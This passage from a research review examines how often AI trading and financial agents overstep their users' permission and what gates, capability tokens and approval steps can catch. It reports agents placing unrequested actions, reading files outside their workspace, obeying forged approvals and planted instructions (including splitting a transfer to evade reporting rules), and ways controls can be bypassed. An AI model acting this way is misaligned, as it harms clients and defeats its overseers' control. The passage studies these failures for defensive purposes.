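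More than a third of the overreach (36.6%) came from tasks in which the unpermitted action did no direct harm, so a test for harm alone would have missed it. Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the action was harmful. Agents overreached in 17.9% of runs when the action was harmful and 20.8% when it was not, a difference that could be due to chance.

More reasoning barely changed how often agents went beyond their permission overall, with rates of 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort. But GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9% with more reasoning, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

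Each task puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. Some tasks use malicious pressure, such as a planted instruction or a forged approval. Others use ordinary pressure, such as a vague request, an expired instruction still in memory, a correct procedure that takes longer than a shortcut, or a colleague who makes an unpermitted step sound reasonable. In 87 matched pairs, agents overreached in 23.5% of runs under ordinary pressure and 17.6% under malicious pressure. Developers have trained models to resist planted instructions, which may explain part of the gap. The malicious texts were also fixed in advance, and an attacker who adapted them to each agent might succeed more often.

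Zhang and colleagues conclude that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overreach in one of them. This goes too far, because every test task contains a pressure chosen to provoke overreach, which many everyday requests lack. But the test misses unpermitted actions that are not on its lists. The scoring seems reliable, as a human reviewer agreed with the judging model's scores in 97 of 100 sampled runs.

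The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times in each configuration. The agent overreached at least once in 24.3% of these sets of three. If every run had an independent 19.2% chance of overreach, the figure would be about 47%. An agent therefore tends to overreach on the same tasks each time, and a client who sees it handle one kind of request properly learns little about how it will handle another.

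### Agents that consulted their principal

In 31.8% of runs, the agent asked the user something before completing the task. It overreached in 14.0% of those runs and in 21.6% of the rest. After the researchers adjusted for the model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, the odds of overreach were still 40% lower in runs in which the agent asked.

This is an association, because the agents chose when to ask. They may have asked mainly in tasks where the limit was easy to notice, and might have respected it even without asking. Adjusting for broad types of task cannot remove such a difference in how noticeable the limits were.

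The comparison also depends on when agents asked. They asked a question in 313 of the runs in which they overreached, but in 214 of those they asked only after the first unpermitted action, too late to prevent it. Counting only questions asked before any unpermitted action would lower the overreach rate among agents that asked to about 5%. But that figure would exaggerate the benefit of asking, because an agent that oversteps on its first move has had no chance to ask.

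An experiment could settle this by requiring agents to ask the simulated user for permission in a randomly chosen half of runs. The result still might not hold for real clients, because the simulated user always answers and always refuses unpermitted actions, which a busy client may not do.

### Judging an action and taking it

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested whether models ask when they should, using 156 short scenarios. Each contains an instruction, some context and a proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. Most scenarios come in pairs designed to differ in one feature, such as whether the action can be undone.

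In one pair, which is close to the running example, the agent proposes to move a meeting. In one version the user has told it to move the meeting, and in the other the user has only asked it to check the calendar for conflicts and report back. Across the 12 pairs of this kind, all ten models chose to act 78 to 100 percentage points less often when the user had not requested the action. Models judging a proposed action can therefore usually tell a request for information from a request to do something.

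Pochampally then turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks for the models to carry out with simulated tools. Every model asked the user less often during these tasks than when judging the scenarios. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission in 47.5% of its judgments but asked the user a question in 4.2% of the tasks. For Gemini 3.6 Flash, the rate fell from 40.0% to 6.7%.

Fewer questions do not necessarily mean more overreach, because an agent that reports the calendar conflicts and stops has no need to ask anything. The two tests also differ in several ways, so the experiment cannot show which difference caused the drop in questions. When the models had tools, they did not see a proposed action, they answered in a different format, and the prompt never mentioned permission. That last difference may matter a lot, since a menu that includes "ask for permission" reminds the model that permission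 is an issue.

The models did much better when a written rule settled whether they should act or ask. When Pochampally gave three of them explicit policies, they chose correctly 97.3% to 100% of the time, and all six errors were unnecessary questions. The same three models made no mistakes at 17 decision points adapted from a retail customer service test.

Human judgment is a less certain standard here than the models' scores might suggest. Three computer science students labelled the 156 scenarios. They all agreed on 79 and had no majority on seven. Their agreement on whether the agent should act was 0.54, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. They were also more lenient than the models. In 8 of the 12 scenarios where the user had not requested the action, most of the students would still have let the agent take it. They might have been stricter about buying shares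 than about changing a calendar.

Agreement with the students is also a poor test of judgment. Pochampally wrote a simple rule that looks for certain words, such as those suggesting risk. It matched the students' majority more often than eight of the ten models did, but its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 pairs.

### Looking up more than the request needs

*OVERACT* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) uses a much stricter standard. It counts every tool call beyond the smallest set that the user's literal words require as a violation. If a customer asks a banking agent to check a balance and it also fetches past transactions, the extra call counts, even though no money has moved.

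The test has 720 requests in eight areas, including banking. All seven models, from the Qwen, DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi families, made more calls than necessary. The average ratio of calls made to calls needed ranged from 1.18 for DeepSeek-v3 to 2.39 for DeepSeek-v4-Pro. DeepSeek-v3 also left out needed calls more often than the other models, so its low ratio is not evidence that it was better at avoiding unnecessary ones.

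The wording of the request had the most effect on how many unnecessary tool calls models made. Each request had a precise, a moderate and a vague version that needed the same tools. Models made almost no unnecessary calls after precise requests, but made 2.7 times as many calls as necessary after vague ones.

Human reviewers rated 340 of the extra calls and considered 71% unwanted, 17% neutral and 12% wanted. The unwanted share was 93% after precise requests and 64% after vague ones. Users therefore sometimes welcome calls that this standard counts as violations. A trading agent may also have explicit permission to look up more than it needs, since Robinhood lets connected agents read all of a customer's accounts. These results are better evidence of how agents interpret requests than of how often they do something their users would object to.

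### What financial tests count as a violation

The financial tests are closer to trading in subject, but they often measure behaviour less like it. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) simulates 31 financial workplaces with working databases and 107 known weaknesses. It records a violation when the agent's tool calls, a change in a database or the conversation meets a preset condition. For example, the agent might look up a customer's loan limit and then approve a larger loan.

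Yang and colleagues attacked each weakness in eight ways, and the success rate ranged from 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5 to 50.0% against Qwen3-Max. In one successful attack, a message claimed that the system was in test mode and asked the agent to split a transfer of 1,000,000 into ten parts. The agent did so, and the smaller transfers would have avoided the reporting rules for large ones.

These figures measure how well the models resist manipulation. They don't show how often an agent oversteps when a client makes an honest request, because the researchers used their 107 legitimate requests only to check safety filters for false alarms. Their results by type of business are also hard to apply to trading, because the scenario list classifies an investment-advice assistant as credit and classifies cross-border transfers as securities.

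*Beyond Knowledge to Agency* (Ding, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents CNFinBench, a benchmark of 29 financial tasks. Three of them test how 22 models respond to manipulation over four messages. Other language models judge the replies and deduct points from 100 for violations such as explaining how to get around a control. The judges therefore score what a model writes, whether or not an order or transfer follows.

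Models did worst when the attacker posed as an employee or colleague. Their average score was about 45, compared with about 61 against outside criminals and 76 against people pushing irrational investment beliefs. Ding and colleagues attribute the low score to models misplacing trust in claimed identities and being unaware of authorization boundaries. In conversations with supposed insiders, the average number of violations rose from 0.25 in the first reply to 0.95 in the second. Part of the increase comes from the test's design, because the first message is a neutral business question and the pressure begins with the second.

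*TradeGauntlet* (2026) comes closer to ordinary trading. It tested whether two Claude models broke conduct rules while doing legitimate tasks in a simulated market, with a decision every minute for 12 minutes. One violation was self-matching, in which a trader's buy order meets their own sell order. This can make a market look busier than it is. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did this in 10 of 30 sessions, and in 2 of 30 when it had a reminder. Claude Haiku 5.5 did it in 3 of 240.

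Nobody was attacking these agents, so the test shows that an agent can break a trading rule while doing what its user asked. But the rule comes from the market rather than the client, and an agent could break it by losing track of its own open orders. With only 30 sessions, Sonnet's true rate could be well above or below one in three.

### Why agents overreach

Vague delegation is the explanation with the strongest evidence. In OverAct, rewording a request changed the number of extra calls even though the request still needed the same tools. The near-perfect results with written rules in DelegationBench are consistent with this, although those cases may have been easier in other ways. Pochampally also cites two studies in which coding agents often went beyond underspecified instructions.

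Vagueness does not explain why an agent fills the gaps by doing more instead of less. Zhang, Wan and colleagues suggest that models behave as if leaving out a needed action were worse than taking an unnecessary one. If $c_-$ is the cost of leaving out a needed tool call and $c_+$ the cost of an unnecessary one, the agent keeps its expected cost lowest by making any call whose probability of being needed is above

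$$\tau = \frac{c_+}{c_- + c_+}$$

If leaving out a needed call is four times as bad as making an unneeded one, the threshold is a 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%, chance that the call is needed. An agent using that threshold would make many calls that are probably unnecessary. This may be sensible for looking up a share price, but it is a bad policy for buying shares. Raising the threshold for purchases would help, though an agent that was sure enough a purchase was needed could still buy without permission. The formula fits the pattern of results, but the researchers do not claim that models calculate this way.

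Agents may also treat access to a tool as permission to use it. When Zhang, Wan and colleagues added unneeded tools to a model's list of permitted tools, the model made more unnecessary calls, roughly in proportion to the number of tools added. Unnecessary calls also increased as the number of available tools rose from 4 to 24, then levelled off. A model might reasonably read a list of permitted tools as an invitation to use them, so the first result partly depends on how the list should be interpreted. Still, it suggests that connecting an agent to a brokerage account with trading switched on makes unwanted orders more likely.

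Evidence is mixed on whether pressure to finish a task leads agents to exceed their permission. In the insider-trading simulations described earlier, agents broke the rules more often under severe pressure. AuthorizationBench includes tasks in which the permitted route takes more steps than an unpermitted shortcut, but the agents that completed the most tasks in the benchmark did not overreach more than the others. Some agents overreached and still finished nothing. For example, Gemini 3.8 Flash, asked to find a quarterly target in its workspace, searched outside the workspace and read a private finance file, then ran out of steps.

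An agent may gradually stray from its limits over longer periods. *FinPersona-Bench* (2026) gives trading agents a mandate and follows them through 200 simulated trading days. When an agent was told to preserve capital, its cash holdings moved further and further from their target as market information built up in its context.

Asking a model to explain itself does not stop it from making unnecessary calls. When models in OverAct had to justify each planned call before making it, they made slightly more unnecessary calls, and the justifications seem to have served as excuses for making them.

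### How much of it comes from misread context

Only some of this overreach consists of context-to-authority failures, in which the agent mistakes something it has read for permission to act. Examples include acting on an expired instruction, a colleague's encouragement or a forged approval. The term does not cover an agent that takes a shortcut because the proper route is slow, or one that fetches extra data hoping to be helpful.

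Nobody yet knows how large the first group is. AuthorizationBench labels each task by the pressure it applies, not by why the agent overstepped. An agent that sees a forged approval might have taken the same action without it. To measure the forgery's effect, researchers would have to rerun the task without it, but the matched pairs in AuthorizationBench replace one pressure with another instead of removing it.

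FinVault tests an attack in which somebody impersonates a person with authority, such as a colleague who says the preliminary checks are done and asks the agent to give final approval. The attack succeeded 4.7% of the time against Claude Haiku 4.5 and 43.9% of the time against Qwen3-Max. An agent that approves a loan because of such a message has mistaken a claim for permission, but these rates apply only when somebody is trying to deceive the agent.

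### From general agents to trading agents

Finance is one of ten areas in AuthorizationBench and accounts for 28 of its 286 tasks. The category includes bank transfers, bills, accounting and insurance claims, but its description does not mention trading securities. The overall rate of 19.2% is therefore not an estimate for trading agents.

Limits are easier to state exactly for a trading agent than for an agent asked to tidy an inbox. A client can, for example, limit an order to 50 shares of one company at no more than $85 each. The results with explicit rules suggest that models would usually follow such a limit if it were in their context when they acted.

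A trading agent may also work for months, accumulating old instructions, plans and news, whereas Zhang, Li and colleagues limited each run to five minutes and 35 turns. Small daily risks add up, as small error rates did in the research memos. An independent 1% chance of overstepping on each of 250 trading days would give a 92% chance of at least one overstep in the year. That chance would be lower if the failures clustered in particular situations, as they did when the researchers repeated their tasks.

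The general findings about wording and access probably apply to trading, because they concern how models interpret requests and tools of any kind. But the client in the running example was not especially vague. "Suggest trades" is a request for information, and models in DelegationBench handled similar requests well when they only had to judge a proposed action. None of these studies gave agents a working brokerage account, asked them only for suggestions and counted how many placed an order.

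## Checks for facts, forecasts and permission

Developers can check an agent's claims against their sources, limit how much money depends on its forecasts, and confirm that the client has given permission before the agent places an order. Each check is designed for one type of failure and mostly misses the other two.

| Failure | Check | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Factual error | Compare claims with their sources and recalculate figures in code | False sources, and correct figures that leave out something important |
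| Forecasting error | Score the agent's probabilities over many forecasts, and cap its positions | Any single bad forecast, and a long run of small losses |
| Overreach | Look for a valid grant just before the action takes effect | Grants that somebody recorded wrongly, and actions that bypass the check |

A gate is a check outside the language model that accepts or rejects an action just before it takes effect. Gates can enforce position limits as well as permissions.

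### Comparing claims and recalculating figures

Recalculation would not have caught the 20-cent misreading in the running example, because the agent's arithmetic was correct. Searching the earnings release for "$1.30" would not have caught it either, because that figure appears in the release. To catch the error, the software would have to require a figure for earnings excluding one-off gains and stop the agent until it provided one.

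In *Recall Isn't Enough*, Tang and colleagues built a check of this kind for personal advice. Their system turns what the user has confirmed into conditions that code can test, and lists the evidence each decision needs. The model outputs its proposed decision as structured data before writing any prose. Code rejects proposals that break a condition or lack required evidence, and if none passes, the system asks a question or declines to decide.

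In 360 test cases, no decision that passed this check broke a rule the code covered. The system committed to a decision in 49% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. Declining was often right, since a reference version with ideal evidence committed in only 61% of cases. When models instead read a person's whole history and faced the same final check, they produced an acceptable decision in at most 9.2% of runs.

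But the system picked up only 1.2% of the visible facts that nobody had listed a condition for, compared with 53% for a model that read the raw history. A checker for research memos could likewise confirm every figure on its list and miss a sentence about a lawsuit.

### Limiting what a bad forecast can cost

Judging an agent's probabilities takes hundreds of independent forecasts, so a firm has to limit losses in the meantime. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes a prediction-market agent with five limits written in ordinary code. Three cap the size of each trade, the total of all open positions, and the amount at stake on any one event. The code also closes any position that has lost a fixed share of its cost, and opens no new ones once the account has fallen too far below its peak.

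Suppose a client has $10,000 and each trade can risk at most $200. If the agent estimates a 90% chance that a contract will pay out when the estimate should be 55%, it can lose no more than $200 on that contract. Fifty such losses would still empty the account, so the account as a whole also needs a loss limit. If that limit is 10%, the agent stops opening positions after five $200 losses, though positions it already holds can lose more.

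A limit also has to apply to the right quantity. *TradeGauntlet* describes a gate that rejects an order for 60 lots (standard trading units) but accepts six orders for 10 lots each at the same price, because it checks each order separately. Capping the total across orders prevents this.

With options, even a cap on the number of contracts may not limit the loss. In an example from *Unbounded Losses, Unchecked Inputs* (Wang and Saxena, 2026), an agent sells a put option, which obliges it to buy 100 shares at $100 each if the option's owner wants to sell. It also buys a put at $95 for protection and keeps $1 a share from the two trades, so it can lose at most $400. If it sells the first put for $1 a share without buying the second, it can lose $9,900, even with the same view of the market and the same number of contracts sold.

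Wang and Saxena scored 26 options-trading systems on their public code and documents. Of the 22 that could place orders, ten enforced some limit outside the model before a trade, and four calculated and enforced a maximum loss. Thirteen of the 26 could incur unlimited losses, including six of the eight interfaces offered by brokers. They chose nine of the systems for variety, so these counts don't estimate how common the gaps are.

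Academic code has weaker safeguards. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena audited the seven trading schemes with released code. None enforced a stop-loss, a position limit or a drawdown limit outside the language model. In TradingAgents, the most widely used academic design, the stop-loss is a field that the model fills in when it writes its report. FinAgent's code contains a stop-loss strategy but never runs it. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the code has neither.

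Claude Sonnet 5.5 read each release three times for this audit, and a separate pattern search looked for order calls and risk limits. The three readings agreed on 56 of 63 ratings. Since none of the seven programs can place an order, the missing risk limits do no harm until someone connects the code to a broker. That person may assume that the program includes the risk controls described in the paper.

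Some prototypes use a language model to translate a firm's written policy into limits. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) warns that this makes a layer that should always behave the same way depend on a model that may not. *Type-Checked Compliance* (2026) instead describes a system that blocks any order without a machine-checked proof that it meets the limits. Such a proof can show that an order for 50 shares is under a limit of 100, but not that the client wanted the shares.

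### How SAGE-Fin decides on a trade

Tang and colleagues built SAGE-Fin, a control that sits between an agent and the software that sends answers, places orders or enforces risk rules. In one demonstration, an agent proposes to buy Apple shares (ticker AAPL) because their momentum is strong. The software has already reserved part of the risk budget for the trade.

The agent's text counts only as a proposal. A program with fixed rules, called the compiler, turns the proposal into a typed request. This is a structured record of the kind of effect the agent wants, its scope, the evidence it needs and any claims it must not make. The compiler rejects any proposal it can't parse. The Apple proposal becomes a request for a live trade.

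Next, the software checks for the required evidence. For a live trade, this may include a fresh price, risk controls, assumptions about slippage, the user's authorization and a walk-forward backtest, which tests a strategy only on data later than the data used to fit it. Any gaps count as coverage debt. In the Apple case, some evidence was stale, and the risk controls and walk-forward test were missing.

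The software then calculates a cap on what the agent may do:

$$A = A_{\text{base}} \wedge A_{\text{evidence}} \wedge A_{\text{state}} \wedge A_{\text{regime}}$$

The symbol $\wedge$ means that the most restrictive combination of the terms applies. For trades, the possible modes, from most to least restrictive, are blocked, diagnostic, educational, paper trading (with simulated money) and small live trades. The base term is the most permissive mode that this kind of request can ever receive. The evidence term becomes more restrictive as coverage debt grows. The state term depends on factors such as the portfolio, existing reservations and recent incidents, and the regime term depends on whether the market looks normal, volatile, stressed or illiquid.

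Suppose three of the terms allow a small live trade, but the slippage assumptions are missing and the evidence term allows only paper trading. The result is paper trading. A stronger signal can't change that, because no term can raise the cap that another has set.

The regime term comes from a hidden Markov model, a statistical model that uses data such as returns, trading volume and the gap between buying and selling prices to infer a market state that can't be observed directly. The cap falls to diagnostic mode if the estimated probability of stress or illiquidity is too high, or if the estimate is too uncertain. The model can only stop trades, not recommend them.

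A request that fits under the cap can get a receipt. Each receipt specifies the account, the exact action, the maximum size, an expiry time and the conditions that must still hold when the agent acts. It also contains a hash, a short code computed from the order's contents, so changing 50 shares to 500 makes the receipt invalid. The software that places orders accepts only execution receipts. The Apple trade had a budget reservation receipt, which doesn't authorize an order.

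The gate repeats the assessment when an order is about to take effect. It compiles the request again from current information, checks that the receipt matches the order and is still valid, and compares the order's size with both the current cap and the cap on the receipt. The gate rejected the Apple trade because some evidence was stale, some was missing, and the proposal contained a promise of profit.

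A small live trade in Microsoft (MSFT) passed. Tang and colleagues also tested a live trade under several budget conditions:

| Condition | Maximum position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Normal budget | 0.50% | Approved |
| Tight limit on the stock | 0.10% | Rejected |
| Risk budget used up | 0% | Rejected |
| Drawdown limit exceeded | 0% | Rejected |
| Stressed market | 0% | Rejected |

After a trade, SAGE-Fin compares the result with what the receipt allowed. For example, if slippage was worse than permitted, SAGE-Fin lowers the cap on later trades.

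A gate that required the user's authorization would reject the purchase of 50 shares for the client who asked only for suggestions, however good the evidence was. But the gate relies on a record of that authorization. If a language model wrongly records "watch this stock and suggest trades" as permission to trade, the gate cannot detect the mistake.

### What the theorem assumes

The main theorem covers any finite sequence of proposals, evidence updates, receipts, changes in circumstances and actions. It states that a controlled effect can occur only after a receipt of the right type for exactly that effect, and only if the receipt's conditions still hold and no essential evidence is missing. Signals, analyses and records of completed steps will never produce an order on their own, however many an agent collects.

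The theorem assumes that every effect passes through the gate. An agent that also had the client's broker password could bypass the gate by logging in and trading directly. The theorem also assumes that the compiler, receipt issuer, evidence sources, clocks and data feeds work correctly. Under these assumptions the proof is short, because the gate's definition already requires a valid receipt. In practice, most of the difficulty is in making the assumptions true, including the assumption that the system has correctly recorded what the client allowed.

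The theorem also does not guarantee that any trade will go through, since a gate that blocked everything would satisfy it. The prototype keeps no record of used receipts, so an agent could reuse a receipt before it expires to place the same order twice. A client who approved 50 shares could then end up with 100. Tang and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

### What 616 matches out of 616 show

Tang and colleagues wrote 28 test cases by hand, added 12 on types of receipt, and generated 576 more by combining features such as market conditions, position size and the age of the evidence. They set the correct decision for each case. A reference program matched all of these decisions, and the prototype agreed with the reference program on all 616 cases.

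The same team wrote the rules, the cases and the expected answers, and used those cases to develop the link between the two programs. If the rules mistakenly let an agent trade without the client's consent below $5,000, the expected answers would contain the same mistake, and the programs would still match perfectly. The test also used structured records as inputs, so it did not measure how well a system extracts a client's wishes from a conversation.

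The correct decision was not to approve in 587 of the 616 cases, so a program that never approved anything would have been right 95% of the time.

The result is good evidence that the code does what its authors intended. It also shows what the final check adds under their rules, since a version that examined receipts when it issued them, but not again when the action took effect, approved 61 of the 587 cases. Tang and colleagues say that none of these figures measures how often decisions would be safe in real use.

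*TradeGauntlet* warns of a similar problem with alerts. Its gates reject any order that would trade against another of the agent's own orders, so its alarm for such trades could not go off. The lack of alerts therefore doesn't show how well the alarm works.

SAGE-Fin's gate for customer answers later handled real requests at the unnamed digital-asset platform. An operational team separate from the builders reviewed the gate and was strongly positive about its usefulness and its fit with the team's own work. User feedback was also strongly positive. The platform let the researchers publish that general conclusion but no figures.

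The review supports the claim that a real service can use such a gate without staff finding it unworkable. Without figures, outsiders cannot tell how many bad answers the gate stopped, how many good ones it blocked, or whether a simpler control would have worked as well. The review also provides no evidence about trades, because the gates for orders and risk rules are only prototypes.

### Tracing where each part of an order came from

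Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI), designed by Santos-Grueiro, checks each part of a tool call separately. For a share order, these parts would include the account, the stock, the quantity and whether to buy or sell. A policy states which sources may determine each part. Text that outsiders can write has no authority by default, but a small trusted program can extract a value from it for one named purpose. For example, a file path taken from an error log can fill only the "path" field.

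CXI tracks which text influenced the model's choices, as well as which words were copied. If an analyst's note led the model to choose "buy", CXI treats the choice as coming from the note, even if the word itself came from a trusted list of operations. With open-weight models, the software can generate each protected field from a prompt that leaves out the untrusted text. Developers can't inspect the internals of commercial models and can control only what each prompt contains.

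CXI requires a separate permission to make the call at all, and it records that permission as used when the action goes ahead. SAGE-Fin's prototype keeps no such record.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI mainly on coding agents. In 192 constructed cases, software that checked only the format of a call allowed unauthorized actions every time, while CXI never did. In 400 live coding tasks, CXI let no unauthorized action through, and the agents safely completed 231. Of the rest, 73 failed because the software couldn't parse the model's output, 61 because the action lacked authorization, and 35 because the agent acted with authorization but did the task wrong.

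This design would be awkward to apply to trading, because a client who lets an agent trade on news wants the news to influence its decisions. It could still work if the client's mandate were precise. For example, trusted code could read an earnings release, calculate whether earnings beat the forecast by 10 cents, and pass on only a yes or a no. The code could not do this for "Buy 50 shares if you like the report", because that condition depends on the agent's judgment.

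### Short-lived permissions

In *AGENTCAP*, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026) give an agent a separate permission for each action instead of access for a whole session. Each permission is a capability token, a digitally signed record that a gateway checks before forwarding a call. In their banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one payment. The agent must first obtain permission to check the balance, and the recipient must appear in a trusted source, such as the user's request, not only in a retrieved document.

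AgentCap was tested on two public benchmarks that plant text meant to make agents misuse their tools. The last column gives the drop in completed tasks when there was no attack.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap | Fall in completed tasks (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% | 3.1 |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% | 7.2 |
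| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% | 11.7 |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% | 5.9 |

Each figure comes from a single run. Some of the remaining attacks were meant only to make the agent write something, which a gate on tools can't prevent. Others used arguments or data fields that the policy didn't cover.

AgentCap protects against outsiders better than against an agent that oversteps on its own. The model declares the purpose of each call, and the software checks only that the purpose is on an approved list. If a broker's policy allowed purchases for "investing", the agent in the running example could declare that purpose and receive a token, even though its client had asked for suggestions. The stock's name would pass the check on sources because it appears in the client's message. The number 50 doesn't appear there, so a policy that also checked the source of the quantity would stop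 the order.

Developers usually have to add controls like these themselves. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, found no built-in authorization in LangGraph, CrewAI or AutoGen, three widely used frameworks for building agents. The Model Context Protocol, which several brokers use, covered part of what they looked for. Dantuluri and Sundi work for a company that sells such controls, but they note that none of the three frameworks is presented as an authorization system.

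### Asking the client

A client can settle questions that the documents in the agent's context cannot. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, agents that asked the user overreached less often, but Pochampally found that models ask less once they are acting. A gate can require the agent to ask instead of leaving that decision to the model.

People who have to approve every action tend to stop reading the requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling computer files, and weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking for approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests in a session. In 31, the approval request did not make clear what the action would do. Because the reports cover only failures, they don't show how often review prevents harm.

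Repeated approval may therefore be a poor sign of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it can reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep working. This is a reason to be cautious about Interactive Brokers' rule that clients must approve at least ten of the AI's trades before it can trade alone, because approvals given without thought also count.

The request may also leave out important information. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) notes that an agent's action may not contain the information a person needs to judge it. "Buy 50 shares?" fully describes an order, but a more useful prompt would add that the shares cost about $4,205, that the client asked only for suggestions, and that $0.20 of the reported earnings came from selling a building. Option trades are even harder to judge because few clients can check a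 claim about implied volatility, the size of the price swings that option prices suggest.

An extra step does not replace human approval if the agent completes it alone. Wang and Saxena describe the broker tastytrade's interface, where an agent submits a trial order, receives a token, and must use that token within 60 seconds to place the real order. The token shows that the two orders match, but no one besides the agent has approved either order.

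Clients can instead write standing rules, but *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) points out that a permission set in advance may not fit a later situation. According to *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), the main alternative to constant approval in commercial products is often another language model that reviews each action, and users may have little control over it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found no product that, by May 2026, had adopted the compromise of asking users only about risky actions.

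### What gates cost

Checks written in code add almost no delay. AgentCap's checks each take less than 0.2 milliseconds, and Dantuluri and Sundi's check takes about 2.6 microseconds. Language models take far longer to decide on a trade. Fetching fresh evidence or waiting for a person can take much longer than running code, but Tang and colleagues publish no timings for SAGE-Fin.

Blocked trades are a larger drawback. In *TradeGauntlet*, agents acted as market makers, who offer to buy and to sell at the same time. The strictest gate reduced Claude Sonnet 5.5's completed two-sided trading by about 15%. Of its 89 rejected orders, 16 would have traded against the agent's own orders, the only kind of violation agents committed in the study. Another 63 broke a rule that had little to do with that problem, which barred orders at more than two prices on one side.

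False alarms matter more when unauthorized orders are rare. Suppose one order in 100 is unauthorized, and a gate blocks all of those but also 5% of legitimate orders. It will block about five legitimate orders for each unauthorized one. A client might accept that for large trades and switch the gate off for small ones.

AgentCap can compound such mistakes, because each refusal lowers the agent's trust score by 30%. Under the default settings, the score starts at 0.8, so three refusals in a row, even mistaken ones, reduce it to 0.27, at which point the agent loses all its permissions.

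Someone also has to write the rules, and can get them wrong. Santos-Grueiro's policy for 24 types of action classified 149 fields and came with 141 tests. A review of the first version found 18 problems, nine of them severe. An automatic check of one AgentCap policy for customer service found that two rules contradicted each other, so no agent could ever receive permission to delete a customer's record.

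Having a language model write the rules saves this work but may block more of what users want. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent, a system in which the model writes rules for each task. With GPT-4o and no attack, agents completed 68% of tasks under Progent and 78% under AgentCap's prepared policies. Progent's rules often rejected legitimate values that the model had not anticipated.

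Few retail clients will classify 149 fields, so brokers and developers will have to write most of these policies. The client in the running example needed only one rule, that the agent may not place orders. A broker can enforce it by leaving the order tool out of the agent's connection.
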